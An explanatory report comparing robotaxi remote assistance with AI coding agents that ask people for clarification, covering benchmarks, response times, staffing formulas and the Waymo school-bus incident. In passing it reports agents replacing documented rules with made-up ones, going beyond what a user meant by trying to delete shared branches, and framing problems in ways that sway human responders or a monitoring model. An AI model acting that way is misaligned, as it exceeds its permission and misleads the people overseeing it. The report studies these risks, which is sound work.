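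The scoring explains some of that, because a task counts as passed only if the agent resolves every blocker. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61 percent of the blockers in the database tasks, which have four on average. If it had the same independent chance of resolving each one, it would resolve all four in about 14 percent of attempts, and at least once in three attempts about 36 percent of the time. That is close to its actual pass rate of 39.3 percent, though the calculation is rough because neither the blockers nor the attempts are independent.

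The four models in the table are also no longer the newest. A longer leaderboard in the same paper includes GPT-5.5, which passed 32 percent of the programming tasks, compared with 1 percent for GPT-5.4. It resolved 55 percent of the programming blockers, which contradicts the paper's claim that no model exceeds 50 percent. GPT-5.5 had the leaderboard's best overall pass rate, but that was only 29 percent.

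Training can also help. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a blocker and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end, it received a further reward based on the share of blockers it had found. The model asked better questions and passed more tasks, and training on database tasks also improved its questions about programming. The low scores therefore reflect particular models in 2026 rather than a permanent limit on what agents can do.

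### Gaps that are hard to see

Agents do much better when the gap is in a short instruction. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) made three incomplete versions of each of 750 small coding problems, 2,250 in all. One version leaves out the goal, another leaves out technical conditions, and the third replaces a precise term with a vague one. Eleven coding agents then questioned a scripted user. GPT5-Coder recovered 95 percent of the missing conditions and averaged about 1.5 turns to clarify each one, compared with about 2.4 for Qwen2.5-Coder.

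The paper exaggerates some differences between agents. Li and colleagues describe GPT5-Coder as about 20 percentage points better than its nearest rivals at spotting missing conditions in its first reply, but their own figures are 66.1 and 63.1 percent. The contrast with HiL-Bench is much larger. The models and scoring also differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but Claude Opus 4.6's drop from 61 to 11 percent also suggests that the location of the information gap matters. An agent can see that a short request does not specify a sorting order, but it has to read two billing rules before it can see a conflict between them.

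Some gaps in a request remain invisible even after the work is finished. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) includes seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version contains all the necessary information. In the other six, the goal, context or constraints are ambiguous or missing. Context includes details such as which data source to use, and constraints specify what the agent may access or change. In one task, the full version is a request for a file's line count, an ambiguous version is a request for a suitable summary, and another version names the file without specifying what to produce.

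The researchers ran five models in four harnesses. A harness is the software that supplies a model with information and carries out its actions. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. Agents succeeded in 76.5 percent of runs when they had all the information, 12.5 percent when the goal was missing, and 19.4 percent when the context was missing.

When the constraints were missing, agents finished the work in 77.5 percent of runs, slightly more often than with full information. But they obeyed the unstated constraints in only 4.7 percent of runs, and no run did both. The test is harsh, since nobody had told the agents about the constraints, but the same thing could easily happen at the shop. If the agent finds only the website's refund rule and never learns that some members have special contracts, it will finish a working cancel button, and nothing will prompt it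 to ask a question.

Huang and colleagues did not answer the agents' questions, but they estimated how much answers could have helped. For each run in which the agent asked something, they replaced the result with the same agent's average result on the full version of the task. This raised estimated success from 12.5 to 36.6 percent when the goal was missing, but only from 0 to 3.2 percent when the constraints were missing. The small gain implies that agents asked for clarification in only about 4 or 5 percent of the runs with missing constraints. The method favors high estimates because it assumes that one question brings back all the missing information, including anything the agent did not ask about.

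How often an agent asks depends partly on its harness. In the incomplete versions, agents running in a harness called NullClaw asked for clarification in 26.6 percent of runs on average, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 percent in the other three. The averages differed more between harnesses than between models, mainly because of NullClaw. So a company may be able to change how often its agents ask questions without changing the model.

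### Which questions are worth asking

An agent that asks about every uncertainty would soon exhaust the people it works with, so researchers have tried to identify the questions that matter. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that keeps a question only if different answers would change what the program does.

The method first generates many possible questions and discards those that are irrelevant or that the instructions already answer. It then writes two plausible answers to each remaining question. For the refund question, one answer would be to refund the unused months and the other to refund nothing after 30 days. The method writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs, such as a member who canceled after four months. On each input, a result counts only if at least two of the three programs for that answer agree.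 If the two answers lead to different results on any input, the agent may ask the question. The refund question would qualify because the two rules would produce $160 and nothing. A question about what to call a function would be dropped because the name would not change the results.

Fang and colleagues tested CONTRA with four models on 419 incomplete programming tasks and 80 complete ones, allowing at most five questions per task. They scored it with a formula like Ask-F1, using a list of correct questions for each task. CONTRA's average score was 41.2 percent, compared with 27.3 percent for the best existing method. When GPT-5.5 decided for itself whether to ask, 59 percent of its questions were on the list, but it asked only 15 percent of the listed questions. With CONTRA, it asked 37 percent of the listed questions, and half of its questions were on the list.

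CONTRA also beat two complete coding agents, scoring 19.9 percent, compared with 9.6 for Claude Code and 10.6 for OpenHands. All three used the same Qwen model, so the result does not show how Claude Code performs with Anthropic's own models. Even at its best, CONTRA missed many of the important questions. Its test also depends on small programs that can run on shared inputs, which would be harder to arrange for a billing system connected to banks and customer records.

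A responder may be unable to answer an important question. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this using reports of software problems, and found that removing some of the information from the reports reduced an agent's success rate from 43.8 to 23.7 percent. Details about the error had the strongest association with success, although the uncertainty was too large for a firm ranking. It is unclear how often reports omit those details, because the paper's table gives 65 percent for missing error details and 33 percent for missing descriptions of the expected behavior, but the text reverses the two figures.

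The researchers then compared questions that users could answer with ones they could not. A user can answer "What URL appears in the error message?" by looking at the screen, but probably cannot say which part of the internal error handling failed. Like a robotaxi, the agent does better when it asks the person to report something visible and works out the cause itself. Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a small model to ask questions that were both useful and answerable. The coding agent it helped succeeded 36.8 percent of the time, about as often as one helped by GPT-5, and the small model asked an average of 3.0 questions to GPT-5's 5.1. The researchers assumed that a user knew whatever the original report contained, but a real user might know more or less.

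The person who set the task may not know that anything is missing. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to the refund case. A shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner tells an agent to add a feature that retries the payment. The shop's records show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so customers will pay twice if the agent follows the instruction. Asking the owner whether to retry the payment would not help, because the owner has already said yes.

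The same researchers examined 100 real conversations between users and coding agents. In 56 percent of them, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. The agent could have worked out 52 percent of the useful later additions from the project itself, without asking. The rest presumably had to come from a person.

Current agents are not good at that kind of reading. Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks in which the project contained all the information but the instruction stated at most two of the five requirements. GPT-5.6-Sol passed 64.1 percent of the tasks on its first attempt with the full instructions, but only 10.9 percent with the partial ones. The eight leading models lost between 53 and 67 percentage points. Any agent that did only what the instruction stated would inevitably have shown a large drop, but these agents were told to investigate the project and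 could also question a simulated user. In 25 of the 100 failures the researchers examined, the agent had replaced a rule documented in the project with one it had made up.

An agent that asks the head of subscriptions about annual plans could run into the same problem. The head of subscriptions might immediately choose the 30-day rule, unaware that 40 companies have contracts entitling them to refunds. Unless the agent has found those contracts and mentions them in its question, it will get a clear but wrong answer from the person who set the task.

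## How long an answer takes

Response time is the time from sending a request to receiving its answer. An agent might wait all afternoon for the head of subscriptions to reply "use the 30-day rule", even though typing it takes a few seconds. Response time consists of waiting for a responder, transmitting the request and the answer, understanding the problem, deciding what to do, and entering the answer. The last three are the responder's own work and together make up the handling time.

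Each part of the delay needs a different remedy. More staff shorten the wait for a responder and a better network shortens transmission, but neither reduces the time a responder needs to read 40 contracts.

*A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) uses experts' descriptions to divide a remote operator's work in much the same way. The operator waits while the car drives itself, receives a notification, assesses the situation and acts. The experts also described work after the answer. If the car does not return to self-driving automatically, the operator tries to stop it and hands over manually. A responder may therefore still be busy after answering, which delays the next request.

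### What robotaxi companies disclose

Senator Markey asked seven companies how long a car waits before a person starts working on its request, and how long the car then takes to carry out the person's instruction. He asked for the average and the worst case at each remote center. None of the companies gave a worst case in their letters. Tesla's reply did not address the question. Motional measures how long its staff take to connect to a car and resolve a request, but gave no figures.

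Some companies were more willing to disclose transmission times. May Mobility reported 100 to 140 milliseconds between its vehicles and its Michigan center, and Nuro reported a total delay of a few hundred milliseconds. Waymo reported a median one-way time of about 150 milliseconds for its US centers and 250 milliseconds for those abroad.

These figures cover only the time data takes to travel. Waymo told Markey that the full response, including the advisor's work, takes "a matter of seconds" on average. Its blog post gives only the transmission times, so a reader could easily conclude that advice arrives just as quickly.

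The distance to the Philippines adds little to the total response time. Doubling the one-way times gives a round trip of about 0.3 seconds for an advisor in the US and 0.5 seconds for one abroad. If the full response takes 10 seconds, the extra 0.2 seconds is 2 percent of it. Remote driving is much more sensitive to delay, because a car traveling at 25 miles per hour covers more than 5 meters in half a second. A car that receives remote assistance steers and brakes for itself while it waits.

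### How many seconds

"A matter of seconds" could mean 5 seconds or 50, and nobody outside Waymo appears to have checked the claim. The certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance program in 2025. Waymo says the audit covered training, daily operations and whether the work met the industry's definition of remote assistance, but does not mention response times. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman mentions "a few tens of seconds" for a request but cites no measurement.

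Even a vague average limits how common slow answers can be. If the average is 10 seconds, at most one answer in 60 can take 10 minutes or longer, because a larger share of such answers would alone push the average above 10 seconds. But Waymo's average presumably leaves out requests that nobody answered, including the many that the automated driving system resolves before a person responds.

In 2023, a spokesperson for Cruise, the robotaxi business of General Motors, said that more than 98 percent of remote assistance sessions were "answered within 3 seconds," according to Newsio's *cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles* (2023). This probably measures how long the car waited for a person to join the session, not how long the full response took. Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles* quotes Cruise's chief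 executive, Kyle Vogt, as saying that many sessions were quick confirmations, while others took longer because staff had to guide the car through a tricky situation.

Cruise's other figures allow a rough estimate of how long a session lasted. Gizmodo's *cruise robotaxis require remote human assistance every 4 to 5 miles* (2023) reports that a session typically occurred every four to five miles and that the cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 percent of the time. At an assumed average speed of 15 miles per hour, four to five miles take 16 to 20 minutes. A session would have lasted 2 to 4 percent of that, or about 19 to 48 seconds.

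This fits Koopman's "few tens of seconds," but the result depends on the assumed speed. It also includes sessions that the car resolved before anyone looked, and it is about a different company's cars from three years ago. Still, 20 seconds seems a reasonable handling time to assume for a simple robotaxi request.

### Understanding a street from a distance

After the video appears, an advisor needs time to understand the scene before deciding what to do. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) explains this with a three-level model of situation awareness. A person has to perceive the relevant parts of a scene, understand how they fit together, and predict what will happen next. Each level depends on the one before it. At the construction site, the advisor has to see the cones, work out which lane they close, and predict whether an approaching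 truck will leave room to pass.

Remote work makes all of this harder because the operator sees only what the sensors capture and the screen displays, with a delay. The same paper cites an earlier study in which people who relied on remote video performed poorly at orienting themselves and identifying objects. Waymo's advisors may do better because they are trained and can see the car's three-dimensional picture of its surroundings.

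No robotaxi company appears to publish how long its advisors take to understand a scene, as distinct from the rest of the response. Waymo judges its advisors on handling time as well as on whether their answers are correct, which may tempt some of them to hurry.

### How long people take to answer agents

No published study appears to report separately how long people typically take to answer agents' questions. The nearest evidence is in *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), which collected about 4,300 sessions of 43 developers using Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Claude Code's AskUserQuestion tool shows the user a question and waits for the reply. *TraceLab* reports that this tool can take minutes to finish, whereas reading or editing a file mostly takes milliseconds to seconds. The timestamps are public, so other researchers could calculate the typical wait.

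They give exact figures for a broader measure, the gap before the user's next message. The median gap was 1.4 minutes. One gap in ten lasted longer than 20.6 minutes, and one in a hundred lasted longer than 13.9 hours. The average was 46.7 minutes, more than 30 times the median, because a few very long gaps raise it.

The gaps are only indirect evidence of how long answers take, because the user may be reading the agent's work, planning a new task or sleeping. The data may also understate typical reply times, because Zhu and colleagues recorded their own daily use of coding agents. A researcher who set the task and is sitting in front of the agent can probably reply sooner than a head of subscriptions who sees a question between two meetings.

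Other logs show a similar pattern. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) reports median gaps between turns of 125 seconds in a set of logs labeled Research and 146.5 seconds in one labeled Chat. In the Research logs, these gaps made up 7 percent of all pauses but nearly 93 percent of the idle time. The longest pause lasted 7.9 days.

A typical user returns in a minute or two, somewhat slower than a remote advisor. The gap is much larger for the slowest answers, because a developer can easily leave an agent waiting overnight, while a robotaxi company could not leave a car in the road for 13.9 hours even once in a hundred requests.

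Approvals should take less time than open questions, because the responder only has to allow or refuse an action. The logs do not isolate approval times either. For Codex, Zhu and colleagues compared how long each action took to run with how long the agent waited for its result. The difference includes software delays and any time spent on approval. The median difference was 0.13 seconds, and only 1% of the differences exceeded 10 seconds. Zhu and colleagues suspect that approvals caused some of the long delays. But nobody can read and approve a command in 0.13 seconds, so most of these actions did not wait for a person.

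Waiting for people took up 92.3 percent of the total time in the developers' sessions, or 64.3 percent if each gap is capped at one hour. A faster model would therefore have shortened these sessions only slightly.

### Reviewing code that an agent wrote

Code review provides more indirect evidence. Like someone answering a question, a reviewer has to understand work they did not do, although reviewing finished code is a different task. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its output with AI. Their data cover 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they are added to the product.

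He and colleagues compared pull requests that the company labeled as AI-written with other pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After June 2025, the AI-written ones took about 20 percent longer from the first human review to acceptance. They received about 9 percent more human comments but did not go through more rounds of review, so reviewers seem to have spent more effort discussing the code without making authors revise it more often.

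The extra time may instead come from developers using AI for changes that were difficult in ways that size does not capture. The 20 percent also measures elapsed time, including hours when nobody was looking at the code, so it does not show how many minutes a reviewer needs to understand an agent's work. Still, it gives no reason to think people can check code faster because an agent wrote it faster.

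He and colleagues also found that the company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier volume while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company kept up by leaving much of the work to automated reviewers rather than by reviewing faster, and the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent. A company whose agents ask too many questions would likewise have to hire more responders, accept longer waits or send fewer questions to people.

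### How many people a shared queue needs

Handling time determines how many responders a company needs. If a fleet of cars sends 300 requests an hour and each takes 20 seconds to handle, that is 6,000 seconds of work per hour, enough to keep 1.67 people continuously busy. If a group of agents sends the same number of requests but each takes 15 minutes, the work would keep 75 people continuously busy.

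The company can't hire exactly 75 people, however, because requests do not arrive at even intervals. After a busy spell, the responders would have no spare time to clear the backlog. The Erlang C formula, which call centers use to plan their staffing, gives the probability that a request has to wait:

P(wait) = W / (S + W)

W = (A^N / N!) × N / (N − A)

S = 1 + A + A²/2! + ... + A^(N−1) / (N−1)!

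A is the amount of continuous work, measured in people, and N is the number of responders. For the cars, A is 1.67. With five responders, W is about 0.161 and S is about 5.149, so the probability of waiting is W / (W + S) = 0.161 / 5.310, or 3 percent. With four responders, it would be 10.2 percent. The agents need 88 responders to bring the probability of waiting below 10 percent.

| 300 requests an hour | 20 seconds each | 15 minutes each |
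|---|---|---|
| Continuous work | 1.67 people | 75 people |
| Responders on duty | 5 | 88 |
| Requests that have to wait | 3.0% | 9.7% |
| Average wait for those requests | 6 seconds | 69 seconds |
| Time each responder is busy | 33% | 85% |

A company needs 21 employees, each working 40 hours a week, to keep five people on duty around the clock. To keep 88 on duty, it needs about 370.

With 88 responders, an agent would seldom wait for one to become free, and any wait would usually be short. The answer would still take about 15 minutes because the responder needs that long to produce it. Hiring another hundred people would shorten the average time by only a few seconds.

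The calculation assumes requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, so it fails during a surge, such as when an outage stops many cars at once. It also assumes that handling times follow an exponential distribution, with many short cases and a few long ones, and that no request disappears while it waits. Real robotaxi requests often disappear, which reduces the work.

Robotaxi companies can forecast some of the variation. Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing. If one of its centers has an outage, the system automatically reassigns the work to another center. It also reassigns an advisor's tasks when they log out for a break.

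The five responders in the example can answer quickly because they are idle two-thirds of the time. In *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, an expert argued that remote operation is profitable only if operators use their waiting time for other tasks, such as monitoring the fleet. But an operator busy with another task may take longer to respond to a car.

### When only the task owner can answer

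The pool of 88 people works only if each of them can answer any request. Another organization might have 100 task owners, each responsible for a few agents that only they understand. If each owner receives three requests an hour and each request takes 15 minutes, the total is still 300 requests an hour, or 75 people's continuous work, but there are 100 people to do it instead of 88.

The waits nevertheless become much longer. Each owner is busy with requests 75 percent of the time, so three out of four new requests have to wait. Under the same assumptions as before, the average wait in front of a single person is:

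average wait = handling time × busy share / (1 − busy share)

When each owner answers their own requests, the average wait is 15 × 0.75 / 0.25, or 45 minutes. In the pool, the average wait over all requests was about 7 seconds. Waits are longer with separate owners because one may have four requests waiting while another has none, and the second owner can't help without knowing the task.

If each request took only 20 seconds, the owners would be busy with requests less than 2 percent of the time, and queues would almost disappear. The wait would then depend on whether the owner was at work. If an agent runs day and night but its owner works eight hours a day, two-thirds of its requests arrive outside working hours and wait eight hours on average. The average wait across all requests is then 5 hours and 20 minutes.

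An owner who is at work may be doing something else when the agent asks a question. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes users who switch to other activities while an agent runs, which can fragment their attention, and others who stay and watch but wonder whether they are wasting their time. Users who switch away have to notice the agent's question and remember what the task was about before they can answer. Those who stay can answer sooner, but they spend the whole wait on one agent.

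Pu and colleagues designed a side chat for users who are waiting. It has access to the main conversation, shows agent decisions that the user may want to review, and lets the user explore related ideas. The chat might help the user answer the agent's next question faster by keeping their mind on the project, but it would not help if the user is asleep or in a meeting.

A remote advisor has neither problem during a shift, because waiting for requests is part of the job.

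### How many agents one person can serve

A related calculation, known in robotics as fan-out, estimates how many machines one person can look after:

fan-out = (working time between requests + handling time) / handling time

If an agent works for 20 minutes and then needs 20 seconds of a person's time, each cycle lasts 1,220 seconds, which is long enough for the person to serve 61 agents. If each answer takes five minutes, the person can serve only five agents, and if it takes 15 minutes, only 2.3.

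| Working time between requests | 20-second answers | 5-minute answers | 15-minute answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 3.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 20 minutes | 61 | 5 | 2.3 |
| 45 minutes | 136 | 10 | 4 |

The table includes 45 seconds because that is the median length of a Claude Code turn, according to Anthropic. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. These figures don't measure the time between help requests, since many turns end because the agent has finished its task.

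When agents work longer between requests, one person can support more of them, and the gain is much larger if answers are short. Going from 20 to 45 minutes between requests adds 75 agents per person if each answer takes 20 seconds, but fewer than two if each takes 15 minutes.

The formula gives an upper limit, because it assumes that each request arrives just as the person finishes the previous one. If Cruise's cars needed help 2 to 4 percent of the time, one person could in theory serve 25 to 50 of them, but Cruise employed one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless vehicles, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*. Vogt saw little financial benefit in reducing the need for help much further.

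The formula also leaves out the time a task owner needs to return to their own work after an interruption. If we assume that takes five minutes, each 20-second answer takes up 5 minutes and 20 seconds of the owner's time. With 20 minutes between requests, the owner can then serve fewer than five agents instead of 61.

### What waiting costs

A car that waits in the road can delay people who have nothing to do with the trip. *When Self-Driving Cars Won't Drive* describes outages in which Cruise vehicles lost contact with the company's servers and could not move for substantial periods. One outage affected nearly 60 vehicles, and stalled cars snarled traffic in San Francisco. A car that waits too long for a responder blocks the street in the same way as one that loses its connection. Even a short delay mattered in Austin, where a Waymo car was in the way for less than three minutes while an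 ambulance needed to pass.

Self-driving companies try to make sure that a missing answer is not dangerous. Interiano explains that Aurora requires a truck to remain safe if, for any reason, a remote specialist does not respond. The truck might, for example, pull off the freeway. Stopping safely protects against a crash, but it does not get the passenger or freight to the destination.

A late answer to a car can also be out of date. If the car rejects it because the road has changed, the advisor's work is wasted and the car may have to ask again.

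A delay is often less disruptive for an agent than for a robotaxi. While the question about annual plans is open, the agent can build the cancel button, write tests for monthly plans or pause, and customers will not notice. AI providers temporarily store a processed copy of the agent's earlier conversation, called a cache, but delete it if the agent is idle for too long. The agent may then have to process part of that conversation again when the answer comes. *TokTier* (2026) calculates from the TraceLab data that the cached share of the agent's input averages 96 percent after a gap of less than a minute, 70 percent after 5 to 15 minutes, and 17 percent after more than an hour.

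For a single agent, the extra cost is small, much less than the cost of paying a finance director to stay available. A median step in Claude Code reuses about 126,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. At the Claude Opus prices that Zhu and colleagues list, reading these tokens from the cache costs about 6 cents, while processing and storing them again costs about 79 cents.

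Waiting is more harmful when the shop has a deadline. If a law requires online cancellation from Monday and the person in charge of refunds is away until Tuesday, the shop could miss the date while the agent waits for an answer.

Waiting for an answer can do more harm when a change is half finished. Suppose the agent has published the cancel button but not changed the billing system when it discovers the conflicting rules. Every member who uses the button during the wait may get the wrong refund. The agent could avoid this by asking before it changes anything, but, as in the HiL-Bench tasks, it may not know what to ask until it has started work. It would be safer to keep the button hidden until the whole change is ready, so that members can keep canceling by email while the agent waits.

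## How good the answers are

On January 12, 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote advisor a yes-or-no question about it. The advisor gave the wrong answer, and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, published a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, in March 2026. According to the account, the bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street at about 7:55 a.m., in clear daylight. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no barrier between them. The bus's red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms, the signs that swing out from the driver's side, were extended. Texas law requires drivers who approach such a bus to stop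 and stay stopped.

The Waymo, which had nobody on board, was coming from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed on the Waymo's side of the road before an advisor in Novi, Michigan, answered "No." The Waymo then drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and so did the car behind it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, without a crash.

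The NTSB has not determined the probable cause and does not appear to have published a final report yet. The headline in the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), therefore overstates the finding. The preliminary account establishes that the advisor's answer was wrong and that the car then moved, but not why either happened. According to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* (January 2026), the investigation would likely take 12 to 14 months, which would put the report in early 2027. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, allows up to 24 months.

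Neither the lack of a US driver's license nor outdated information from a slow connection convincingly explains the advisor's answer, though the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks about both. The advisors without US licenses work in the Philippines, and this one was in Michigan. The car had stopped for the bus before it sent the question, and the stop arms were still out when the car drove on, so video that was a few seconds old should have shown the same signals.

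The wording of the question may have contributed to the wrong answer. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, and "No" could answer either. The advisor may also have looked at the wrong vehicle, missed the lights or pressed the wrong button. The public evidence does not favor any of these explanations.

This question was about as easy as a robotaxi's questions get. The bus was in front of the car, there were only two possible answers, and an advisor did not need to know Austin to recognize a stop arm. Narrow questions make wrong answers less likely but do not prevent them.

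### Why the car accepted the answer

Markey's office cites the Austin case as a reason to doubt the seven companies' assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. It also asks why the car followed the advisor's answer.

The companies' own descriptions suggest why the car in Austin did not reject the advisor's false answer. Waymo's letter describes a system that refuses unsafe path suggestions, and Motional gives the example of a car that will not proceed if there is an object in its planned path. A car can make this kind of check with its own sensors. In Austin, however, the advisor supplied a fact rather than a path. The lane past the bus may have been clear, in which case a check for obstacles would have found nothing wrong. Driving on was dangerous and illegal because the bus's signals were on, but the advisor had in effect told the car that they were not, which removed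 its main reason to reject the answer.

The companies' claim may therefore hold for many bad suggestions but fail here. When a car waits for a cyclist to cross a suggested route, it is checking the advice against something it can detect itself. It has much less to check against when it asks a person about the very thing it is unsure of.

Waymo had already fixed a different problem with school buses. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo told NHTSA, the road safety regulator, that a software release in the fall of 2025 had changed how its cars predicted the behavior of other road users. Some cars stopped for a school bus, then drove on because the software wrongly determined that they were blocking it. Waymo linked 12 citations to this behavior, all between September 25 and November 14. By November 17, it had updated every affected car to prioritize staying still for a bus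 with active signals over getting out of its way.

The January incident came after that update. The new rule could help only if the car registered the bus's signals as active, so a wrong "No" might keep the rule from working.

In November 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the update had worked. Most of the school bus incidents under review happened after Waymo finished installing the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. It is unclear how many incidents involved a remote advisor, so one cannot tell from them whether advisors often give wrong answers.

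Waymo also told CBS News it was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Koopman roughly estimated that the cars' violation rate was perhaps ten times worse. Neither claim is specifically about advisors, and a car can break the law without asking anyone for help, as happened with the 2025 software problem.

### How companies grade their advisors

Waymo grades its advisors on correctness as well as handling time. It logs every interaction, and team leaders review a sample to find gaps in advisors' knowledge, which they address in monthly coaching sessions.

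Tesla's senior staff audit randomly chosen help requests to judge whether the responder took the correct action. May Mobility's managers review records and watch advisors during live shifts. When they find a session that an advisor could have handled better, they turn it into a training simulation.

Motional publishes weaker measures. It evaluates advisors on speed and on whether they successfully complete sessions. Unless "successfully" includes checking the answer against what was happening on the street, the Austin session could have scored well, because the advisor answered and the car got moving again.

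That comparison is easy for a stop arm, which is either out or not. It is harder when an advisor proposes a path around an obstacle, because several paths may be acceptable and the best one may depend on what other drivers do next. Waymo does not explain in its letter how its reviewers define a correct answer in such cases.

None of the seven letters gives an error rate. Markey also asked for details of any crash, near miss or similar event that remote assistance had contributed to. Waymo replied five weeks after the Austin incident and withheld the information as confidential. May Mobility also withheld its information. Interiano, answering for Aurora, didn't answer the question and repeated that the company's specialists only advise the trucks. Motional reported no crashes or near misses that its remote staff had contributed to, but Markey's office says Motional's cars typically operate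 with a person on board who can supervise them.

Reviewing a sample can miss rare mistakes. Suppose advisors get one answer in 1,000 wrong and a team leader reviews 500 randomly chosen answers. The probability that the sample contains no mistakes is:

0.999^500 = 0.61, or 61 percent

To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below one in 1,000, the company would have to review about 3,000 answers and find no mistakes. This assumes that reviewers catch every mistake.

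An error rate that low could still matter for a large fleet. Waymo provides 400,000 rides a week. If advisors answered one question for every ten rides, which is only a guess, one mistake per 1,000 answers would mean about 40 wrong answers a week. Most might only delay a car, but an average error rate gives a wrong answer about a school bus the same weight as one about a dirty seat.

Companies also differ in what they do after a mistake. Waymo immediately withdraws the advisor's certification until they have retrained. Interiano says Aurora staff investigate how an error occurred and may change the software or the procedure. If the wording of the school bus question misled the advisor in Michigan, retraining that person would not fix the question for other advisors.

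### How an agent's answer goes wrong

An advisor's mistake about a stop arm is easy to spot afterward on video. But a bad answer to a software agent may look sensible, and the person who gave it may never find out it was wrong. The online shop's refund question could go wrong in at least five ways.

| What goes wrong | Example | Why the agent may not notice |
|---|---|---|
| The responder lacks context | The head of subscriptions chooses the 30-day rule without knowing that 40 companies negotiated refunds | The answer is clear and comes from the person who set the task |
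| The responder trusts a misleading summary | The agent calls the 30-day limit "outdated," and an engineer agrees to remove it | The answer confirms what the agent had assumed |
| The responder approves by habit | After 20 harmless requests, an engineer approves one that changes live billing records | A careless approval looks the same as a careful one |
| The responder lacks authority | A support worker chooses a rule that only the finance director may set | The support worker may have good reasons for the choice |
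| Later work makes the answer obsolete | The finance director agrees to refund 12 members, and the agent then finds 3,000 more in an older database | The answer was correct when the director gave it |

Summaries are especially risky because the responder often sees only the agent's description of the problem. Waymo's advisors can check the car's interpretation of the street against the camera feeds. An engineer answering an agent can open the billing code, but a short question with a confident explanation gives them little reason to check it.

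Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports some evidence of this risk from a language model that decides whether to allow Claude Code's riskier actions. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its earlier actions. When Anthropic included that material, the model became worse at judging actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic thinks the shorter record was easier to read and left less room for the agent's framing to influence the decision. The test involved a model, not people, and Anthropic tested the explanations and results together, so it doesn't show how much the explanations alone would mislead an engineer.

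Hiding the agent's explanation would not work for every question. An approver can judge a command to delete a database from the command itself. But nobody can choose between two refund rules without being told what each one does, so for that question the responder needs the agent's explanation and a way to check it.

An answer can also be correct but apply to less than the agent thinks. One user in Anthropic's incident log asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (copies of a project's code). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the ones on their own computer. In most of the dangerous actions that Anthropic's automatic approver missed, it recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that something the user had said covered the action. An agent could similarly treat permission to change one billing record as permission to change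 them all.

Answers to cars have less time to go wrong in this way. The answer about the cones applies to one car at one construction site, and the car discards it if the road changes. An agent might apply a refund rule for weeks, including in parts of the program that the responder never considered. To notice that the answer no longer fits, the agent would need a record of what the responder knew when they gave it.

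### Questions of fact and questions of preference

Whether a school bus has its lights on is a question of fact, so the advisor's seniority and authority don't affect whether the answer is correct. "Which refund policy do we want?" is a question of preference, so whoever has authority over refunds decides the answer. If that is the finance director, an engineer who thinks the policy is stingy cannot overrule the decision by citing the code.

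Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. The percentages are approximate because Claude sorted the decisions itself.

A task owner can still choose something that defeats their own goal, even if the agent implements it correctly. Suppose the head of subscriptions wants the cancel button because her team receives too many emails, and she chooses to refund nothing after 30 days. Members who cancel in April then find they have lost eight months of payments and write to complain, so the team could end up with more emails than before.

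She knew her own preference but was wrong about how members would react. Many preferences depend on facts like this, which makes them hard to grade. A reviewer can check the bus answer against the video, but to judge the refund answer, they would need to know what the shop was trying to achieve and what happened after the change. Even then, people might disagree about whether an unhappy member was worth $160.

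The agent can reduce the risk by separating the two kinds of question. It could ask the legal staff whether any contracts guarantee refunds, estimate how many members each rule would affect, and then ask the person in charge which result they prefer. This would take more of people's time than a single question. The agent could also overdo it, because a task owner who has already considered the complaints does not want the agent to argue about them.

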